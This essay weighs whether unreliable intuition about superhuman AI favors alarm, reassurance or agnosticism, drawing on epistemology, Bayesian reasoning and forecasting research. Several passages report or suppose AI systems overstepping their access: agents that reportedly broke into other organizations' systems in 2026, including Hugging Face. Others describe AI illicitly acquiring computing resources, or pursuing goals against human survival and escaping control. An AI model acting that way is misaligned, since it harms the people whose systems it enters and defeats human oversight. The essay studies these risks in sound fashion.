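# Whether Unreliable Intuition About Superhuman AI Favors Alarm, Reassurance or Agnosticism

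## Intuition, its limits, and the argument about superhuman AI

Superhuman AI is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People disagree about when such a system will exist, but some researchers predict that building one would end in catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many people reject this prediction on first hearing because it sounds absurd. Others reply that this reaction is worthless as evidence, since nobody has ever dealt with a mind stronger than a human one.

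An engineer might read a book about AI risk, admit that she can't find the faulty step in its argument, and still think it absurd that a computer program would kill everyone. A colleague might reply that her sense of the absurd came from a life spent among people, animals and ordinary machines, none of which could outthink her, so it has no bearing on something that could. He is claiming that her reason for dismissing the book is a bad one, which doesn't show that the book is right. Most of the dispute is about how much follows if he is right about this.

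### When intuition deserves trust

An intuition is a judgment that seems right to a person who has not inferred it from stated reasons. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival camps in the study of intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that showed errors in intuition, while Klein had done field studies of experts whose intuition worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported, with some surprise, that they agreed on most of the important points. Both accepted the view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind something stored in memory that provides the answer.

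For intuition to be reliable, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can notice and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could detect a life-threatening infection in an infant before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock trading fails the first condition. If public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, buyers would already have bid up its price, so a trader can practise for thirty years without finding a pattern to learn. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political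 forecasting in the same class, citing research in which experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

People cannot tell by introspection which sort of intuition they are having. Confidence tends to depend on how coherent the information is, whatever its quality. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics showed that his assessments had almost no validity, yet he still felt certain. Skill is also narrower than it looks. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and an analyst who judges a company's prospects well may have no idea whether its shares are cheap. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

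A verdict on superhuman AI doesn't obviously meet either condition, because there is no series of past cases to learn from and no feedback. The verdict could still be right. Rules of thumb that don't come from any particular skill are often useful, and Kahneman and Klein claim only that they deserve less trust than intuitions rooted in specific experience. Experts are also often good at noticing when a situation fits no familiar pattern, and the engineer may be accurately sensing that superhuman AI would fit none. But a person who senses this can easily say that superhuman AI will not happen, which is a different judgment.

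### The Moorean shift

The engineer could defend herself without claiming any special skill. Take a simple argument for catastrophe:

1. People will build superhuman AI.
2. If people build superhuman AI, at least one such system will pursue goals that conflict with humans' staying alive and in control.
3. If a superhuman AI pursues such goals, humans will fail to stop it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all three premises must also accept its conclusion of catastrophe. But someone who finds that conclusion absurd can run the argument backwards and infer that at least one premise is false, even if she can't say which. She is surer that the conclusion is false than that the premises are all true. Philosophers call this a Moorean shift, after G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by saying that he was surer of having hands than of any premise they could offer.

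It is often sound to reject an argument because its conclusion seems false, even before finding the error. A schoolchild shown a neat algebraic proof that 1 equals 2 can know that it contains a mistake before finding the division by zero.

In a valid argument, doubt about the conclusion cannot exceed the combined doubt about the premises. Suppose the engineer gives each of the three premises a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 90%. Her doubts add up to 30%, so her credence in catastrophe must be at least 70%. If she insists on 1%, her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 99%, and she must give at least one of them a credence of 67% or lower. She cannot consistently keep all four of her original numbers, and which she should change depends on what her 1% rests on. The schoolchild's confidence that 1 is not 2 rests on arithmetic. If the engineer's rests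 on a feeling, which numbers she should change depends on how reliable that feeling is.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski came close to this move in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He laid out six premises for catastrophe, from the existence of thinking minds to an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself. Then he asked his audience to picture visitors in robes who announce that a UFO is coming in two years and whose case seems airtight after an hour. He would still turn them away, because everything in his experience suggests that he is dealing with a cult. (He also attacked the argument for catastrophe on its merits, for instance by doubting that a complex mind would have simple motives.) The intuition in the UFO story is about the people making the argument. Humans have plenty of experience with persuasive groups that hold strange beliefs, and none with superhuman AI, so intuitions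 about AI could be entirely unreliable without undermining the talk's suspicion of the argument's advocates. But that suspicion is weak evidence about AI, because it is based on how the advocates look and behave and takes no account of what they argue.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspects that people's reasoning is usually less respectable than this. In his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he describes a common way of reasoning: the prediction would change everything if it were true, it isn't obviously true, and changing everything would be inconvenient, so it must be false. He admits to reasoning this way himself about falling sperm counts. He also half defends the habit, because people without it would have overturned their lives for dozens of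 disasters that never came. But that only supports the habit as a way to ration attention. Inconvenience is no evidence that a prediction is false, so someone who rejects a prediction because it is inconvenient has not made a Moorean shift.

### The domain argument

The second colleague's reply, spelled out, is the domain argument:

1. An intuition about a kind of case is reliable only if experience with cases of that kind trained it.
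2. Nobody has the relevant experience with superhuman AI itself.
3. Nothing that people do have experience with is similar enough to superhuman AI to count as the same kind of case.
4. An unreliable intuition should carry little weight in deciding what to believe.
5. So the intuition that AI catastrophe is absurd should carry little weight.

The first premise generalizes from Kahneman and Klein, whose evidence concerns professionals who make the same sort of judgment repeatedly. For the premise to be true, their conditions for reliable intuition must also apply to a layperson's single judgment of a large claim about the future. That seems a fair extension, since such a judgment is even less like the nurse's than the trader's is. Natural selection can also train intuitions, as it perhaps did with the fear of snakes, but it would not have trained any about superhuman AI, which human ancestors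 never encountered.

The second premise holds only if people lack a body of cases in which they have watched such a system act and learned how things turned out. They have such cases for narrow tasks like chess, where players have lost to programs, but not for a system that is better than humans at nearly everything.

The argument depends most on the third premise, where "kind" can be read broadly or narrowly. Superhuman AI would be new in being a mind stronger than any human's, but it would also be software, a commercial product and a tool made for a purpose, and people know a good deal about all of those. The premise is true only if the features that make superhuman AI new are the ones that decide whether catastrophe follows. The narrowness of skill gives the premise some support. If skill at predicting temperature doesn't extend to hail, skill with office software may not extend far either.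 But some parts of the question of catastrophe may be familiar. For example, people have had many chances to see whether companies cut corners when they race each other.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* agrees that people should be unusually unwilling to trust their gut about existential risk, or x-risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), before hearing the arguments. But its author also thinks people forget that they can know something relevant without being able to state it, and that anyone with a persistent doubt should try to put it into words. The researchers did roughly this with the nurses. A blood test could confirm what the nurses had noticed, but there is no such test for a doubt about superhuman AI, so once someone has put it into words it has to be judged as an argument.

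In the fourth premise, "little weight" is easier to defend than "none", because reliability comes in degrees and the first three premises don't show that the intuition is completely unreliable.

The domain argument also does not answer skeptics who don't rely on a sense of the absurd. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the case for catastrophe because they find too little empirical evidence for it. They may be mistaken about the evidence, but the domain argument does not show that they are. Two wider objections to the argument's reach are that it undermines confident predictions of catastrophe as much as confident predictions of safety (the symmetry objection), and that it may undermine itself.

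### Losing a reason and gaining a contrary one

If the domain argument works, the engineer loses her reason for thinking the prediction false, but she doesn't gain a reason for thinking it true. Philosophers would call the argument an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief, rather than a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the belief false.

A man sees that the thermometer outside his kitchen window reads 30°C and concludes that it is hot out. His wife tells him that the thermometer broke last winter and has read 30 ever since. She has given him an undercutting defeater, a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence but not a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. It may still be hot. If she had come in from the garden shivering, he would have had a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe that his conclusion was false. The distinction comes from the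 philosopher John Pollock. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates the undercutting kind with a factory visitor who sees widgets that look red and then learns that red lamps are shining on them, although the widgets may still be red.

McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* adds two details that matter for AI. When a defeater takes away a justification, the original ground remains but no longer justifies the belief, just as the thermometer still reads 30. Similarly, the engineer may accept every premise of the domain argument and find the prediction as absurd as ever, but the persistence of that feeling gives no reason to reject the prediction. Defeat can also be partial, so that a ground supports the belief less but still supports it.

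Bayes' rule shows how far an undercutting defeater can move her. In odds form, her odds of catastrophe after noticing the feeling equal her prior odds multiplied by the probability of having the feeling if catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of having it if catastrophe is not coming. Suppose she starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks the feeling is four times as probable if the prediction is false. Her odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%. A complete undercutting defeater sets the ratio of those two probabilities to 1, because she would have the feeling either way, and her credence returns to 20%. Raising it further would require something else, such as an independent argument or evidence that her feeling errs in a known direction, like a thermometer that always reads five degrees low.

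The 20% in the example is made up, and real people start from very different figures. The man in the kitchen can fall back on knowing that it is July, but it is much less clear what the engineer can fall back on.

### Three verdicts, and the gap between belief and action

The three main answers, alarm, reassurance and agnosticism, can each be a claim about belief or about action. As beliefs, alarm is a high credence in catastrophe, reassurance is a low one, and agnosticism is the view that the evidence supports no confident credence either way. Agnostics differ over whether to express this as a middling number, a wide range, or no number at all. As claims about action, alarm means taking drastic measures and reassurance means carrying on much as before, while agnosticism alone does not settle what to do.

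People who think AI is more dangerous often favor stronger measures against it. Astral Codex Ten puts MIRI's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at roughly 95 to 99%, and MIRI wants an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable. Alexander's estimate is below 25%, and he prefers gradual measures, such as keeping AI companies honest and studying how AI systems acquire goals.

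Someone can think a catastrophe unlikely and still want precautions against it. In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell calls himself a thoroughgoing agnostic, meaning that he doesn't know which way of estimating the risk is best. He spreads his confidence over several methods and leans towards about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe this century from all causes, including AI. He regards anything from 0.1% to 5% as reasonable, and concedes that the numbers are basically made up. Although 1% is low by ordinary standards, he wants society to spend a non-trivial amount on investigating and reducing such risks, though nothing like all its resources. He compares this to a nuclear power plant, which he would expect to employ safety engineers even though he puts the chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime below one in a thousand. Someone who dismissed AI catastrophe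 as absurdly improbable would therefore disagree with Chappell much less than they might suppose.

In much of the argument about intuition, people confuse how likely catastrophe is with what should be done about it. When someone argues that nobody can rule catastrophe out, which might be enough to justify precautions, listeners hear a prediction of doom. Someone else argues that catastrophe is improbable and thinks this shows that precautions are a waste, but probability is only part of that question. Others dislike the thought of a ban on AI research so much that they lower their estimate of the risk until a ban looks silly. The domain argument, if it succeeds, bears directly only on belief. It removes one reason for thinking catastrophe unlikely, but doesn't establish how large a risk must be to justify the burden of reducing it. Agnosticism doesn't settle the policy question either, because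 although a person can suspend belief indefinitely, a legislature that postpones its decision about a ban lets the research continue in the meantime.

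## The case for agnosticism: if intuition fails, it fails for both sides

The engineer's colleague told her that nothing in her life had trained her feelings about superhuman AI. She could reply that the same is true of him. He has never met a mind stronger than a human one either, and if he expects such a mind to escape human control, that may be partly because the story comes easily to him. This is the symmetry objection, which holds that the domain argument counts against his confidence as much as hers. People who press it usually end up as agnostics.

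### The objection in premises

In a weak form, the objection concerns only raw feelings. Some people find AI catastrophe absurd, others feel dread at the thought of it, and if experience trained neither feeling, neither should count for much. The colleague can grant this at no cost, because he will say that he relied on an argument and never on dread. To trouble him, the objection has to apply to the steps of his argument as well:

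1. The domain argument discredits an intuition because no relevant experience trained it, whichever side the intuition favors.
2. Anyone who argues for catastrophe must judge how plausible certain steps are, such as that a superhuman AI would have goals that conflict with human survival, or that humans would fail to stop it.
3. People make those judgments largely by intuition, because they have never watched such a system act.
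4. So the domain argument discredits those judgments as much as it discredits the feeling that catastrophe is absurd.
5. Nobody has other evidence strong enough to justify confidence in catastrophe or in safety.
6. So nobody should be confident of either.

The first premise is hard to reject. The colleague could claim that intuitions of absurdity err more often than intuitions of danger, but he would need evidence for that new claim.

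He is more likely to object to the third. Suppose he thinks that a superhuman AI would defeat humans as easily as humans defeat chimpanzees. Some people find the comparison obvious and others find it silly, and neither group has past cases to consult, so both seem to be relying on intuition. But he may have better support than that. A weak chess player can predict from a grandmaster's record that he will lose to her, without foreseeing a single move. If the steps toward catastrophe have support of that kind, the objection doesn't apply to them.

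The fifth premise matters most, because without it someone could reject every intuition and still be confident. Most arguments for agnosticism are attempts to defend this premise.

### What happens to the numbers

Suppose the engineer and her colleague agree about all the evidence apart from their feelings, and this evidence alone would justify a 10% credence in catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. She finds catastrophe absurd, and thinks she would be 20 times as likely to feel this way if no catastrophe were coming. Her odds fall to 1 to 180, a credence of about 0.55%. He feels dread, and thinks he would be 20 times as likely to feel it if a catastrophe were coming. His odds rise to 20 to 9, a credence of about 69%, and the gap between their credences comes entirely from their feelings.

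If both discard their feelings, both return to 10%. Even a partial discount removes most of the disagreement:

| Weight given to the feeling | Credence of the person who finds it absurd | Credence of the person who feels dread |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 0.55% | 69% |
| 5 to 1 | 2.2% | 36% |
| 2 to 1 | 5.3% | 18% |
| none | 10% | 10% |

The 10% in the last row is what the two people's other evidence already supported, not a compromise between them. If that evidence had supported 60%, both would have returned to 60%, and the domain argument would have left them both alarmed.

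So the argument is neutral only if both sides relied on intuition equally. Suppose the colleague reached 69% from good evidence and felt no dread. He stays at 69% while the engineer rises from 0.55% to 10%, so the domain argument helps his side. Now suppose she reached 0.55% by looking for evidence of catastrophe and finding little, as Barnett and colleagues did, while he reached 69% out of dread. She stays at 0.55% and he falls to 10%.

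People may not know how much they rely on intuition. Someone might read an argument for catastrophe and raise his credence, then feel dread and raise it again, even though the argument caused the dread. If he discards the dread, he only stops counting the argument twice.

### Hume and the need for experience

The calculation ends in agnosticism only if the remaining evidence is thin. The Scottish philosopher David Hume offers a reason to think it is. He held that people learn what causes what only from experience. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he imagined Adam, newly created with perfect powers of reasoning, looking at water for the first time. Adam could see that it was clear and liquid, but he could not have worked out from this that it would suffocate him.

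The claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would destroy humanity is a claim about cause and effect. On the Humean view, people can't establish such a claim just by thinking, however clever they are, the way they can prove a theorem about the angles of a triangle. They could learn whether it is true only by observing AI systems, and nobody has observed a superhuman one.

Hume also distrusted long arguments about practical affairs, warning in *Of Commerce* that when someone connects too long a chain of consequences, something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. Even without surprises, if each of ten steps is 90% probable given the ones before it, the chance that all ten hold is only 35%. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines each link in the usual chain for AI, from an intelligence explosion (AI systems that rapidly improve themselves) to superintelligence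 to lethal misalignment (a system whose goals turn out to be deadly). The economist Tyler Cowen, who describes himself as a radical agnostic about extinction from AI, similarly objects to arguments with too many parts.

These points also count against confidence in safety. Someone who expects things to go well may be assuming that companies will test their systems, that the tests will expose the dangerous ones, and that companies will then hold those back. This is also a chain of assumptions, and nobody has seen all of them come true for a superhuman system. Besides, if one route to catastrophe requires a long chain of events, that makes only that route improbable. If there are several routes, their probabilities add up (less any overlap), so someone who argues against them one at a time may underestimate the total risk.

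A strict Humean asks for too much if she demands experience of superhuman AI itself. Adam could have learned that water might drown him by watching a sheep drown. Hume allowed people to reason from similar cases, so the question is whether existing AI systems, companies, or contests between unequal opponents are similar enough to count. That was already the doubtful premise of the domain argument. An empiricist also has to consider new evidence, including the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, whatever those incidents show. El Louadi finished his paper in November 2025, before they happened.

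Hume went further and treated preferring one argument to another as a kind of feeling. If he was right, the third premise of the symmetry objection is true of every argument about superhuman AI, but also of every other argument, including his own. John Danaher raised a related worry about lost knowledge when he compared predictions of AI doom to skeptical theism, the view that humans can't judge a god's reasons.

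### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor give a more practical argument that the remaining evidence is thin. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) lists three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

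Induction requires a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers in the same city. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, which is good enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that the difference from car insurance is one of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

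Deduction needs a reliable theory. Asteroids are the exception among extinction risks because physics supplies one. Astronomers can extrapolate how often large impacts happen from thousands of observed small ones, and they can calculate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power a human-level system would need, which assume that it would need about as much as a brain. Those assumptions are far less reliable than the ones about asteroids, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

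Without a reference class or a theory, people can rely only on judgment, and their judgments differ greatly. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at most a hundredth of that. Few people changed their minds, even though they had a financial incentive to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might produce. Estimates have hardly converged since then. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports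 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%.

A forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers enormously and still have an excellent track record, which makes it hard to tell good forecasters from bad. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she would give 1% to something with a one-in-a-million chance. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take on the order of a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between forecast and outcome, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score.

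They conclude, partly for political reasons, that governments should not base policy on these numbers. A government that restricts what people may do, for instance by forbidding a company to release a model openly, owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject, and a forecaster's hunch isn't one. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or to private companies using the results, and they accept that the evidence could improve.

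Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position, and their *At a glance* still lists the 2024 essay as foundational. They repeated the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but further research might find out. This is somewhat at odds with the 2024 essay, in which they expected little evidence to change anyone's mind. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects the "speculative" category in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan counted existential threats among the "valid things to worry about". After the incidents of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control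 incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking, though they think much of their framework held up.

### From "unknowable" to "low"

The argument supports distrusting a forecast of 0.01% as much as a forecast of 10%, and critics think Narayanan and Kapoor apply it unevenly. In their essay, they list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. For example, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They call for policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, but don't require that those policies also help if the risk is high. They also describe restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely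 to increase the risk of extinction. A commenter under the essay asked how anyone could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this in a footnote. They argued that advocates of restrictions cite high estimates to justify limiting other people's freedom, so those advocates carry the burden of proof and must answer charges of upward bias. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if people ever used them to justify restrictions. This is reasonable as a rule about who must justify what to whom. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent without any view about how many defendants are guilty. But for the same reason, the burden of proof doesn't show whether catastrophe is improbable. It can give a government a reason not to act on a guess, but only if holding back counts as the default.

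A newspaper editorial also moves from ignorance to reassurance. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) opens with the screenwriter William Goldman's remark about the film business that "nobody knows anything", applies it to AI, and then reassures its readers. It offers reasons, including that recent incidents resulted from ordinary engineering flaws and that experts have reached no consensus that AI will cause extinction. But they have reached no consensus that it won't, and if nobody knows anything, the lack of consensus either way shouldn't comfort anyone. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes numerical estimates of doom as only seemingly precise, but it urges readers to examine the actual pathways to disaster and expects new risks to resemble old ones more than people admit. That expectation may be right, but it comes from its authors' experience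 with environmental alarms, not from agnosticism about AI.

Uncertainty can even rule out very low probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that in five years she will have good reason to put the probability of catastrophe at 5% or more. Then her credence today must be at least 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, because a rational credence is the average of the credences her future evidence might justify, weighted by their likelihood. If she insists on one in a million, she is also claiming to be almost certain that she will never find good reason to worry, which very few people who call the future of AI unknowable could claim.

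This gives no universal minimum, however. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* disputes the common assumption that a disaster with a smaller precedent must have at least a 1% or 5% chance of happening on a vastly larger scale. The 0.5% in the example came from the person's own expectations about her future evidence. Someone with good grounds for different expectations could give a lower probability, but ignorance alone wouldn't justify one.

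In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor handle uncertainty more evenly. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions are wrong. They favor resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover, and several measures they recommend, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. But they also want governments to cautiously encourage open releases of AI models for now, though they admit this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That advice makes sense only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is a fairly remote danger. In 2026 they again argued for resilience and against exceptional restrictions, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

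### Ranges instead of numbers

An agnostic who distrusts single numbers can adopt an imprecise credence, which is a range or set of probabilities instead of just one. She might put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% to 50% and decline to pick a figure within that range because her evidence gives her no reason to prefer one to another.

If she has to pick one number, it depends on how she spreads her confidence over the range, which her evidence doesn't settle. Spreading it evenly gives an average of about 25%. If she spreads it so that each doubling counts equally (as much confidence between 1% and 2% as between 10% and 20%), the average is about 8% and the median about 2%. The principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favors one over another, doesn't determine which spread to use. Narayanan and Kapoor notice a version of this problem in forecasting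 contests. The scoring rules are based on the assumption that each forecaster has one true number in mind, and a forecaster with a wide range does best by reporting her average, even if the median is closer to what she would call her belief.

Keeping the range avoids that choice, but it can leave her unsure whether catastrophe is likely even after she gets strong evidence. She updates an imprecise credence by applying Bayes' rule to every number in it. Suppose she learns something that is five times as probable if catastrophe is coming. The bottom of her range rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the top rises from 50% to 83%, so she still can't say whether catastrophe is likely. In odds, the two ends started 999 times apart (1 to 999 against 1 to 1), and they will stay 999 times apart after any evidence that she applies to both in the same way. She would need evidence that favored catastrophe by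 999 to 1 before her whole range reached 50% or more.

If a person's range includes every probability strictly between 0 and 1, it stays the same whatever she learns. Evidence moves the individual probabilities, but together they still fill the whole range. Philosophers call this inertia. Someone who started in complete ignorance and represented it with this range could watch a thousand superhuman AI systems behave perfectly and learn nothing about the next one.

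She can avoid this problem by starting with a narrower range, but then she has to justify its endpoints. Chappell's range of reasonable estimates, for example, stops at 5%, and explaining why it doesn't extend to 20% requires the kind of justification that the range was supposed to make unnecessary. Such a range is still useful because it shows how much of the answer comes from judgment, which a single figure of 1% would hide.

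### Two kinds of cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of being unable to foresee an action's effects. In simple cluelessness, a person has no reason to expect the unforeseen effects to be good rather than bad. If she helps a stranger across the street, she delays a few drivers, who meet other people at slightly different times, and eventually different children are born. One of them might become a tyrant and another might cure a disease. For every story in which helping the stranger leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. So she can treat the distant effects as cancelling out and help the stranger.

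Complex cluelessness arises when a person has real reasons on both sides and can't tell how to weigh them. A charity that hands out bed nets saves children from malaria. It also affects how fast a population grows, and there are serious arguments both that this makes things better in the long run and that it makes them worse. Here the distant effects don't cancel, because the arguments on the two sides aren't symmetrical.

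Adding a small bonus to one option helps to tell the two apart. Someone who is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails will choose heads if it pays an extra dollar, but someone who can't decide between two careers will still be undecided if one of them pays an extra dollar a year. Complex cluelessness is like the career choice, and Greaves suggests that imprecise credences may describe it better than a single probability does.

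Restricting AI research is a case of complex cluelessness, if the arguments on both sides have any merit. A restriction might slow the arrival of a dangerous system. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that limiting who can build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few hands and create single points of failure, which might make a catastrophe more likely. These arguments concern different mechanisms, so they need not be equally strong.

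If intuition about superhuman AI fails for both sides, estimating the probability of catastrophe still requires weighing dissimilar considerations about companies, computers and goals. People easily assume instead that the two failures cancel out, leaving a credence of 50% or no reason to think about the matter further. That would fit a case of simple cluelessness, in which nothing favors either side.

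### Does an unprecedented catastrophe have a probability?

Some agnostics think this weighing can't produce a number, even in principle. The LessWrong essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* defends a careful version of this view. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks would all arrive at roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity is canonical, even though no human has seen such an impact, because everyone accepts the physics and each new observation of the sky brings the estimates closer together. The chances that AI will wipe out humanity or bring about a utopia are not canonical.

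Suppose catastrophe is likely on one framework and unlikely on another, and both have predicted everything so far equally well. Then another year passes without a catastrophe. Both frameworks predicted this, the first because it holds that AI isn't yet powerful enough to be dangerous. The ratio of the probabilities they gave to a quiet year is therefore about 1, so by Bayes' rule a person's odds between the frameworks should stay about the same. Economists say that such data only partially identify a quantity, which means that the data can confine it to a range but not to a point.

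She also can't easily find a neutral starting point. One well-known proposal is to favor simple hypotheses, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses each one. Every extra bit halves the starting probability. But the length depends on the programming language. If switching languages shortens a story about deceptive AI by ten bits relative to a rival story, the starting odds between them change by a factor of 1,024. The length of the programs needed to translate between the languages limits how much the odds can change, so the essay doesn't conclude that any number is as good as any other.

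It adds a second difficulty, about what counts as a catastrophe. If the event is a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite period of observation can confirm it, because humanity might still recover later. Any procedure that sorts simulated futures into catastrophes and non-catastrophes after a finite time will therefore sort some of them wrongly. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by Greaves, surveys several definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value. The difficulty is much smaller for the forecasting tournament's question about human extinction by 2100, because that question has an answer by a fixed date.

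A commenter on the LessWrong essay objects with a story about aliens whose planet has never suffered a large impact. One night they see an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They wouldn't call their chance of extinction unknowable, because they know physics and geology. The commenter argues that there is likewise already an enormous amount of evidence about algorithms, economics and geopolitics that bears on AI catastrophe. People arguing about the risk appeal to models of how such things work, and others challenge those models with facts from other areas. The commenter thinks an ideal reasoner with enough patience could settle these arguments.

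The essay responds that the aliens agree about how impacts work, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. More data won't help unless the rival frameworks predict different things. People sometimes disagree even about which side a piece of evidence supports. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software, one person sees a dangerous capability and another sees a useful tool for defenders. In 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, many people in AI safety saw a crisis in alignment, but Kapoor and Narayanan saw support for their view that warning signs appear while AI agents are still far from causing serious harm.

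Much depends, then, on whether the frameworks predict the record equally well, which the essay assumes more than it shows. Kapoor and Narayanan's admission that they had expected companies to take better precautions suggests that the predictions sometimes differ. If an event is twice as probable on the dangerous view as on the safe one, seeing it would move someone who gives the dangerous view a 10% chance to 18%. Five independent events of that kind would move her from 10% to 78%, and five that were twice as probable on the safe view would move her to about 0.3%. So ordinary evidence could in principle do what the commenter claims. In practice, people can adjust a framework afterward to fit whatever happened, and then the evidence no longer helps decide between the views.

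As a remedy, the essay proposes that the two sides name an observable event in advance and agree on what it would mean. It suggests an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources on its own. Both sides would have to agree that such an event would come before a catastrophe of the feared kind, and that seeing one should raise everyone's estimate of the risk. If AI systems then became far more capable and no such event occurred, the alarmed side would have to lower its estimate.

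## The case for reassurance: when nothing can be foreseen, keep to the ordinary expectation

Some people agree that nobody can foresee what superhuman AI would do, and still aren't worried. They think someone with no special knowledge of a new technology should expect what new technologies have usually brought, a lot of upheaval but no extinction. Only strong evidence should change that expectation, and if the agnostics are right, nobody has any. On this view, the engineer can give up her feeling that AI catastrophe is absurd and still think it unlikely.

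### Cowen's argument

Tyler Cowen gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He thinks nearly all living Americans have lived "outside of history", with their country dominant and no truly radical change in technology, and that AI will end this. His main comparison is the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's day really foresaw these effects, and people at the start of the fossil fuel era were little better at predicting what would follow. Cowen thinks people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, though imperfectly, but that nobody is good at predicting the medium or long term.

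He therefore considers it a mistake to argue with predictions of catastrophe on their own terms. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely and extinction from AI as one distant possibility among many. He thinks people who think hard about the subject grow gloomier because destroying is easier than creating, and easier to describe. One word ("boom!") is enough to describe destruction, but it is hard to say how a whole society will function after a great change. So, on his account, the longer someone reasons about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic she becomes, and she mistakes her pessimism for foresight.

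Cowen then says that society should "take the plunge" and go on developing AI, a conclusion about action that he supports with separate arguments. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, and AI would at least bring immense benefits and might help with other existential risks. He also argues that if the United States waited, China would handle alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. He favors work on alignment and has funded some of it.

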